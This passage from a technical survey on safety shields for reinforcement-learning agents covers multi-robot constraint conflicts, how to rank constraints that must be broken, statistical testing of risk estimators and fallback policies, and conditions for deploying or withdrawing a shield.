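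Fully trained agents collided in about 3% of runs without a shield and in none with a verified shield. An agent that had lost its distance sensor collided in 78% of runs without a shield. A shield against collisions alone prevented all of these collisions but often left the agent going back and forth until time ran out, so it reached its goal in only 40% of runs. The rule against repetition raised this to 47%, and choosing the safe action closest to the agent's own proposal raised it to 69%. About 1% of runs in these last two tests ended in a collision because the shield's few sensor beams missed an obstacle. The proof does not cover obstacles that the sensors miss. Calculating the replacement action fast enough for a real machine remains an open problem.

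### Limits on speed and braking

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, build limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, into the safe set itself. Their shield works on a grid and calculates these quantities from recent positions. With one time unit per step, the speed is $s_t-s_{t-1}$ and the acceleration is:

$$(s_t-s_{t-1})-(s_{t-1}-s_{t-2})=s_t-2s_{t-1}+s_{t-2}$$

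Suppose a car has two free cells between it and a wall, and its speed may change by at most one cell per step. If its last move covered three cells, its next must cover at least two, which takes it to the last free cell. The move after that must cover at least one, so the car hits the wall. If its last move had instead covered two cells, it could move one more and then stop. Whether the car can avoid the wall therefore depends on where it was one step earlier, so a shield that checks only the current position can't distinguish the two cases.

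The program uses the same kind of game as Alshiekh and colleagues' method, but each state in the game is a short history of positions. A limit on acceleration requires the shield to store two positions, and a limit on jerk requires three. Cano and colleagues prove that some environments require this much memory. Their shield blocks only the actions it must, and it always leaves at least one action allowed if the agent starts in a state from which the limits can be met.

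A grid with 1,000 positions has up to a million histories of two positions and a billion of three. To reduce the work, the program starts with the simplest limit and adds the others one by one, discarding a history as soon as its most recent part is hopeless under a simpler limit. In one test this removed about 90% of the histories and cut the calculation from 48 to 19 seconds. In another it removed none and the calculation took slightly longer. The largest problem exceeded the one-minute timeout with every method. In simulation, agents with more limits drove more slowly and turned less sharply, so the task took them longer.

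### Conflicts with several neighbours

Most collision-avoidance filters for robot teams use a separate constraint for each pair of robots. Suppose three robots are in an aisle too narrow for passing and must stay at least 0.5 metres apart. The middle robot is standing still, and the other two are approaching it from opposite sides at 2 m/s. Each can travel another 1.8 metres before it is too close to the middle robot. All three can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s².

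A filter that checks one pair of robots at a time detects no conflict. An outer robot and the middle one need only 1 metre if the outer one brakes and the middle one backs away. The two outer robots together need 4 metres to stop and have 4.1 metres before they come too close to each other. But the middle robot takes up space between them and can't back away from both. The two gaps have only 3.6 metres to spare in total, and the outer robots need 4 metres to stop, so at least one gap must shrink to 0.3 metres or less.

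Control engineers call this the leaky corner problem. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems*, describe it for vehicles with several neighbours, where a state can be safe with respect to each neighbour separately and still leave no action that is safe for all of them. Wu and colleagues prove that such states exist for three robots. Even if each pair can count on only a share $\theta$ of a robot's braking, they reappear in any chain of $m$ robots for which $\theta(m-1)>1$. That takes four robots when the share is one half and twelve when it is a tenth.

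A filter's optimisation problem is infeasible if no action satisfies all the constraints. Wu and colleagues call an infeasible problem a conflict if the robot could still satisfy each constraint separately. In their warehouse simulation, 98% of the infeasible problems were conflicts. In the other 2%, the robot had already used up the margin of at least one constraint.

In four of the paper's five scenarios, all 466 violations began within one second after a conflict involving one of the affected robots. A conflict had occurred in the preceding second at only 1.9–3.3% of all robot time steps, so this pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It also agrees with the paper's proof that every loss of safety begins with a conflict if the filter has the right braking figures and enough room when each constraint starts. These figures don't show how often a conflict leads to a violation.

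Between 20% and 70% of episodes had a violation, depending on the scenario. Most violations were shallow. The deepest intrusion had a median of 10–17% of the required distance, or 5 to 9 centimetres if that distance is half a metre. In more than half of the cases, the robot was not moving towards the person or object when the violation began. Most conflicts arose when people closed in on a drone or on a robot with a hazardous load, and the simulated people never stepped aside. Real people usually would, so violations are probably less frequent in an ordinary warehouse.

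Some conflicts disappear if the robots divide the braking differently. Suppose the outer robots in the aisle have 2.2 metres to spare instead of 1.8. If each pair shares the braking equally, the middle robot has to accelerate left and right at once, which is impossible. If the outer robots do all the braking, they need about 0.91 m/s² and the middle one can stay where it is. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) presents a method that calculates such a division automatically. It reduced the share of infeasible steps from roughly 50% to 6.2%, and the number of runs with a violation from 118 to 24 out of 160. The method also compares the braking required by the constraints with the braking available, which shows whether stronger brakes or different filter settings could resolve a conflict.

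The task policy can also learn to avoid situations where every available action breaks a constraint. Wu and colleagues trained a policy behind the filter with a penalty for infeasible problems, which became 18–41% less frequent. Violations still occurred in 11–65% of episodes. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) estimates in advance where constraints could conflict and trains the policy to enter that region as little as possible.

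### Conflicts between agents' shields

When every agent has its own shield, one agent's permitted action can make another's constraint impossible to meet. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) show this in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* with a line of cars, each of which must keep a safe distance from the car in front. For most of the cars, no individual shield can guarantee this distance, because a car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and a damaged car stops and can no longer control its distance to the car in front.

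The solution is to let each car's shield rely on the shield of the car behind. The program starts at the back of the line and computes a shield that keeps the last car from hitting the car ahead. That car's shield can then assume that nothing will hit it from behind, and so on to the front. The cars don't need to communicate on the road, and computing the shields separately takes seconds instead of hours. But if a car without a shield joins the line, the car in front of it can no longer assume that it won't be hit from behind, and its own shield depends on that assumption.

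The same paper's test for combining two shields on one agent is that they must share at least one allowed action in every state. If one shield allows only braking and the other only accelerating, the agent can't obey both, even though each may be correct by itself.

### Choosing which constraint to break

If a violation is unavoidable, the shield still has to produce an action. One option is to relax the constraints. The filter adds a slack variable $\xi_k\ge 0$ to each constraint, which measures how far the action falls short of it, and a weight $w_k$ that makes this costly:

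$$\min_{a,\,\xi}\;\|a-a_{\text{task}}\|^2+\sum_k w_k\,\xi_k^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_k^{\top}a\ge c_k-\xi_k$$

Here $g_k$ and $c_k$ describe the $k$-th constraint. Wu and colleagues' filter uses a formula of this kind with the same large weight for every constraint. Autenrieb and Spiller relax only the constraints for less critical neighbours and keep the most urgent ones strict, so the relaxed constraints are no longer guaranteed to hold.

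Equal weights can lead the filter to break both constraints. The robot at 1.5 metres must brake at 1.33 m/s² or more to avoid the obstacle, but at no more than 1 m/s² to protect the load. If both shortfalls are penalised equally, and the weights are large enough to make the task policy's preference negligible, the filter picks the midpoint, about 1.17 m/s². The load breaks and the robot still hits the obstacle at 0.7 m/s. Making the collision weight 100 times as large as the load weight reduces the impact speed to about 0.1 m/s. A strict ranking avoids the compromise by first meeting the more important constraint in full and then coming as close as possible to meeting the other.

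| Response | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the collision above the load | 1.33 m/s² | no impact, load breaks |
| Rank the load above the collision | 1 m/s² | impact at 1 m/s, braking spares the load |
| Relax both equally | 1.17 m/s² | impact at 0.7 m/s, load breaks |
| Take the action with the lowest collision risk | up to 3 m/s² | no impact, load braked at up to three times its limit |
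| Raise the load limit to 1.4 m/s² | 1.33 m/s² | no impact, load survives if the old limit had a reserve |
| Alert a person and keep going | none | impact at 2 m/s after 0.75 seconds unless the person reacts |

Taking the least risky action works only if the risk estimator covers every constraint and distinguishes between them. A critic that scores every violation as 1 would rate a broken load and a collision as equally bad. Lowering a requirement is reasonable if the requirement includes a margin for comfort or wear, but the designer has to know the size of that margin in advance. Alerting a person is suitable when there is time to decide, as with an aircraft that has already stopped on a taxiway, but a robot 1.5 metres from an obstacle needs an automatic response first.

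It also helps to know which constraint to relax. In 52 cases where the filter had no solution, Sah and Keshavan's method picked out one interaction between robots, and relaxing the constraint on that interaction restored a solution in 94% of them. That constraint is not necessarily the least important one. If it involves a person, relaxing several less important constraints may be better.

### Who decides the ranking

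Optimisation cannot determine how much a broken load matters compared with a collision, because that is a judgement about harm. The organisation responsible for the robot should make that judgement before deployment, with advice from safety engineers and the people who work near the machine. If nobody does, the filter's weights set the priority by default, as the equal weights did for the fragile load. Wu and colleagues list priorities that favour people as a next step for their filter.

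The designer needs the ranking before training the fallback policy, which trains with it, and the organisation should review it whenever a new type of robot or load arrives. The shield can still rank constraints of the same kind while the robot is running. For example, it makes sense to deal with the nearer or faster of two identical robots first, as Autenrieb and Spiller's filter does with its most urgent neighbours.

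The ranking of constraints should depend on what the robot might harm. Putting collision avoidance ahead of protecting the load is right if the obstacle is a person and the load is a box of glasses, but wrong if the obstacle is an empty carton and the load is a container of acid. If the robot can't tell a person from a carton, the safer default is to treat every unidentified obstacle as a person.

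## Testing a shield before relying on it

If a shielded truck crashes in 2% of its test runs, the crash rate alone doesn't show whether the risk estimator missed the danger or the fallback policy handled it badly. It is therefore best to test the estimator first, then the fallback policy, and then the whole system. Testing the parts separately also takes less simulation time, because the tester can start the simulator in a dangerous state instead of waiting for the agent to reach one.

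### The risk estimator

The tester collects state-action pairs, runs each one in a simulator and records whether a failure follows. After the action, the simulator has to use the same continuation policy on which the estimator's predictions are based. If those predictions are based on a good fallback policy but the simulator leaves a poor task policy in control, the estimator will appear to underestimate risk.

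Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs turn out to be dangerous, meaning that a failure follows, and the shield's threshold is 5%:

| Risk score | Average score | Pairs | Failures predicted | Failures observed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0.2% | 800 | 1.6 | 1 | allow |
| 1–5% | 2% | 135 | 2.7 | 3 | allow |
| 5–20% | 10% | 45 | 4.5 | 6 | block |
| Above 20% | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | block |

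An estimator is calibrated if failures follow about as often as its scores predict, and this one comes close in every row. But an estimator that gave all 1,000 pairs a score of 2% would also predict exactly 20 failures, and it would be useless. The tester therefore also counts missed dangers, which are dangerous pairs that the shield allows, and false alarms, which are harmless pairs that it blocks:

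| Shield | Missed dangers | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5% | 4 of 20 (20%) | 49 of 980 (5%) | 94.7% |
| Threshold of 1% | 1 of 20 (5%) | 181 of 980 (18.5%) | 81.8% |
| Allows everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 980 (0%) | 98.0% |

The shield that allows everything makes the most correct decisions, because only 2% of the pairs are dangerous. Twenty dangerous pairs are also too few to measure the miss rate precisely. Four misses in 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 44%, while 40 misses in 200 would narrow the range to 15–26%. An adversary can supply the extra dangerous pairs, but the tester should leave them out of the calibration table because they would make failures look too common.

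Balanced accuracy averages the share of dangerous cases blocked and the share of safe cases allowed, which corrects for dangerous cases being rare. But a filter can score well on it and still let through too many dangerous cases. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) compared several filters for a simulated car. Two had a balanced accuracy of 93%, but one classified 2.8% of unsafe states as safe and the other 12.3%. In test drives, the first kept the car safe 94% of the time and the second only 77%.

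### The fallback policy

Tests of a fallback policy should start from the states where it will take over. To find these states, the tester runs the task policy behind the shield and saves the full simulator state at each takeover, including the agent's speed and load. The tester then runs the fallback policy many times from each saved state. Some runs should start a step or two after the takeover point, to allow for delays in a real machine.

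Random starting states are usually too easy. Seo and colleagues tested two fallback policies for the simulated car, one from a filter that knew only the failures in its training data and one from a filter that also avoided unfamiliar situations. They first used about 10,000 starting states from which the car could stay safe, and then 181 of these in which it was heading for the obstacle:

| Fallback policy | Safe from all starting states | Safe when heading for the obstacle |
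|---|---|---|
| Known failures only | 98% | 63% |
| Also avoids unfamiliar situations | 97% | 82% |

The first policy looks slightly better over all starting states, but it fails twice as often in the states that matter.

A small failure rate per takeover adds up over an episode. If the fallback policy fails in 2% of takeovers and each episode has three takeovers, about 5.9% of episodes will end in failure. A new task policy will trigger takeovers in different states, so the tester has to collect a new set of these states for it.

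### The whole system

The next test runs the task policy, shield and fallback policy together. These invented results for two shields, with 1,000 episodes each, show why the measures belong in one table. A violation ends the episode:

| Measure | Shield A | Shield B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with any violation | 1% | 9% |
| Violations while the fallback was in control | 8 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
| Steps with an intervention | 22% | 3% |
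| Task completed | 81% | 89% |
| Ran out of time | 18% | 2% |
| Median time of completed episodes | 140 steps | 95 steps |
| Average of safety and task success | 90% | 90% |

Both shields have the same score in the last row, although B has nine times as many violations. AdvEx-RL's combined metric, which multiplies a safety score by progress, can hide differences in the same way.

The other rows also help identify what to repair. Shield A usually detected the danger, so its fallback policy may be weak or take over too late. Shield B rarely intervened before a violation, so its estimator probably misses dangers. Median completion times should be reported with the timeout rate, because if a shield stops the agent in every difficult episode, the median covers only the quick, easy ones.

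### What zero failures proves

A test without a single violation gives an upper limit on the violation rate. If the true probability of a violation per episode is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

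The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Even 100,000 episodes without a violation may not be enough for a large fleet. If its trucks complete 100,000 deliveries a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean three violations a day. One violation during the test raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

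The episodes must be independent. A thousand runs that repeat ten warehouse layouts with small variations contain much less information than a thousand different layouts. If the tester finds a failure and repairs the shield, they have to restart the count with new episodes, because the repaired shield has been adapted to the old ones.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 1,000 of the 100,000 clean episodes had a wet floor, the bound for wet floors is 0.3%, a hundred times higher than the overall figure. If none did, the test gives no bound for wet floors.

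### Tests under changed conditions

The tester should vary the conditions deliberately and report the results for each one separately. Suppose a truck has no crashes in 950 episodes on a dry floor and 20 crashes in 50 episodes on a wet one. The overall crash rate is 2%, but the rate on a wet floor is 40%.

| Change | What to vary | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Mass, friction, braking power, delays | Staying within the range used in training |
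| Sensor error | Noise, late readings, missing objects | Giving the shield the true state and only the task policy the errors |
| Disturbed actions | The task policy's proposals and, separately, the executed actions | Changing only the proposals, which the shield can reject |
| Adversary | Pushes, sensor errors or opponents' moves | Reusing the adversary from the shield's own training |

Disturbing the proposed actions simulates a bad task policy, while disturbing the executed actions simulates faulty motors or brakes. A shield may handle bad proposals very well and still have no defence against faulty hardware.

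The last test needs a new adversary because the fallback policy has already learned to resist the old one. In the pendulum tournament, one controller lost about twice as many games against another adversary as against its own. The tester freezes the finished system, treats it as part of the environment and trains an adversary to cause violations in it. It is better to train several adversaries from different random starting networks than just one, and to report the worst result.

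If no adversary causes a violation, the adversaries may be too weak. One check is to train them in the same way against the agent without its shield, where they should cause violations. Another adversary can learn to delay the agent, so the tests cover deadlock as well as crashes.

### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Tests can cover only the conditions the tester thinks of. Seo and colleagues' filter, Uncertainty-aware Imagination for Safety Filtering (UNISafe), is designed for situations missing from its training data. It uses camera images and a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers $z$ and predicts how $z$ changes after an action.

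Such a model can be badly wrong about unfamiliar events. In one example, its training data never showed the simulated car entering a certain forbidden area. The model predicted that a car in that area would jump out to a safe place. A shield that relied on this prediction would allow the car to drive in.

UNISafe detects unfamiliar transitions by training five or ten additional networks on the same data, each from a different random start. They tend to agree about familiar transitions and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The filter measures their disagreement $u$ in a way that separates lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, and includes it in the safety margin:

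$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is negative for a known failure, $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable disagreement and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is also negative when the disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$. The fallback policy learns from this combined margin, so it steers away from unfamiliar situations before reaching them.

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top one on the stack. Each filter faced 1,000 random starting positions:

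| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter that covered only known failures, but it replaced about five times as many actions and ran out of time more often. The simpler uncertainty measure, which doesn't separate lack of knowledge from randomness, led to the fewest failures but also to fewer completed tasks than using no filter.

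On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each knocked over a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe. These replays show how a filter responds to bad proposals, but not how often it would interrupt good ones.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ using conformal prediction on familiar runs kept out of training. In the simulations, they chose it so that, with at least 95% probability, a new familiar run has no more than 5% of its transitions above the threshold. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the networks may all make the same wrong prediction about something absent from their training data. Seo and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only this component, not the safety of the whole system.

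More training data can make the extra caution unnecessary. With 50 random drives added to the car's safe training runs, UNISafe's balanced accuracy was 93%, compared with 84% for the filter that accounted only for known failures. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

### Shields compared with constrained training

The main alternative to a shield is constrained optimisation during training. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) compares eight such algorithms with and without a shield. The agents recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients with diabetes. Each agent trained on one patient and then treated others, whose bodies respond differently.

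The main measure is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For seven of the eight algorithms, this share was 8 to 13 percentage points lower with unfamiliar patients than with familiar ones. With constrained policy optimisation, for example, it fell from 87% to 77%. With the eighth algorithm, it was below 40% for both groups.

The shield predicts each patient's glucose level from recent readings and makes the agent less likely to choose actions that would take glucose out of range. It improved the results most for patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, raising the result for constrained policy optimisation from 82% to 95%. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield, because its corrections overshot and caused large swings in glucose.

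The learned shield sometimes had a similar side effect. For patients without a pump, it raised one algorithm's time in range from 77% to 82%, but their glucose variability rose from 29% to 33% of the average level. Such swings are harmful in themselves, and reporting only time in range would have hidden them. The shield also gives weaker protection than most in this field because it usually only discourages risky actions and suspends its predictions between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors had made it overreact.

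Rao and colleagues provide a second comparison. They tested a safety filter, three constrained-training methods and their own method, which learns safety and reward together, on 11 simulated movement tasks with an adversary. Each method had five training runs per task and 300 test episodes per run:

| Method | Tasks with an average cost of 0.00 | Highest average cost | Tasks with more reward than the filter |
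|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | 7 | 0.35 | – |
| Rao and colleagues' joint method | 7 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Projection-based constrained policy optimisation | 2 | 1.00 | 4 |
| PPO with an adaptive penalty | 0 | 152.87 | 7 |
| SAC with an adaptive penalty | 2 | 17.06 | 5 |

The filter was much safer than the three constrained-training methods, but its reward was often lower. The joint method did better still on most tasks, although the researchers who ran the comparison also developed it. The average of 152.87 is also misleading, because the spread that Rao and colleagues report fits one training run with a cost of about 760 and four with almost none. A designer using this method would probably get either a fairly safe policy or a very unsafe one.

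Comparisons of this kind are easy to bias. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found that in some, only the safe agents had easier starting conditions or carefully tuned settings. In others, the ordinary agents had to continue after crashes that no real machine could recover from. Without these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

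### Statistical assurance for a learned safe set

Many shields rely on a learned safe set, the states from which the fallback policy should be able to keep the agent safe. A simple check is to draw random states from the set and run the fallback policy from each. If $n$ runs produce no failure, the $3/n$ bound applies to the share of the set that is unsafe. If some runs fail, the designer can shrink the set, but then has to account for having used the samples to change it.

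Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, correct the set during the test and still obtain a guarantee. Their example is a drone that has to overtake another and reach a gate without breaking safety rules. The method works in these steps:

1. It draws several thousand random states and simulates the policy from a small separate group of them, to learn how reliable its own error estimates are.
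2. It picks the state where the current set is most likely to be wrong, usually near the boundary.
3. It simulates the policy from that state and corrects the set.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimated error, with a margin from conformal prediction, is low for every remaining state.

If $e$ is the share of all states that the final set puts on the wrong side of the boundary, the guarantee is:

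$$\Pr\big[e\le\bar\epsilon+\alpha+\epsilon_\alpha\big]\ge 1-\beta-\delta$$

The term $\bar\epsilon$ grows with the number of states the method had to pick, while $\alpha$ and $\epsilon_\alpha$ come from the conformal margin. The right-hand side was about 90% in the experiments. With two of the drones' 12 state variables free to change, the bound on the error was about 10%, of which 8 percentage points came from the conformal margin. The bound rose to about 17% with three free variables and 21% with four.

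A successful run with two free variables needed at most 222 simulated flights. Earlier methods by Lin and Bansal gave bounds as low as 0.3%, but the version that achieved this needed the most samples. Their bounds cover only unsafe states wrongly included in the set, while the bound of Deglurkar and colleagues also covers safe states wrongly left out of it.

Even a low bound on the error can be misleading for a shield, because it averages over states drawn evenly from the whole space. If 1% of all states are misclassified and all of them lie in the 5% nearest the boundary, a fifth of the states in that strip are misclassified, and those are the states where the shield has to decide whether to take over. The tester should therefore also measure the error on recorded takeover states.

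Some guarantees hold only on average over many possible calibration sets, as *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) explains, while others hold with a stated confidence for the set actually used. In the earlier example with 99 calibration cases, average coverage was 95%, but about one calibration set in 20 would give less than 91%. An operator has only one calibration set, so the second kind of guarantee is more useful. Neither kind limits the size of a rare error. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that an estimated reachable set can contain a new outcome with the promised probability and still be far from covering every state the agent could reach.

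### Conditions for deployment and withdrawal

The operator should set the conditions for deployment before seeing the test results. A reasonable minimum is:

- The upper bound on the violation rate is below the agreed limit in every condition that the agent will meet, not just on average.
- The fallback policy passes its test from recorded takeover states.
- The new adversaries stay within the same limit, for disturbances at least as strong as those expected in use.
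- Task success and completion times are good enough that staff won't be tempted to switch the shield off.
- The agent has a safe place to stop, and someone is available to respond when it does.

An operator who withdraws a shield must also stop the agent or hand control to a person or a simpler controller. The operator should do this after any serious violation, and after minor ones if they happen too often to be consistent with the agreed limit. For example, if the limit is one violation in 1,000 episodes and the fleet has completed 2,000, a shield that met the limit would have less than a 2% chance of six or more violations.

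Violations are rare, so a change in the intervention rate often reveals a problem before violations do. If the shield intervened at 3% of steps during testing and now intervenes at 8%, the task policy, the sensors or the environment has probably changed. A sudden fall also needs an explanation, because the estimator may have stopped detecting dangerous states. Planned changes also call for new tests before the agent resumes operation.

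Seo and colleagues add a rule to UNISafe that halts the robot and calls a person if even the fallback policy's action would lead to an unfamiliar situation. In their Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block had a different colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.
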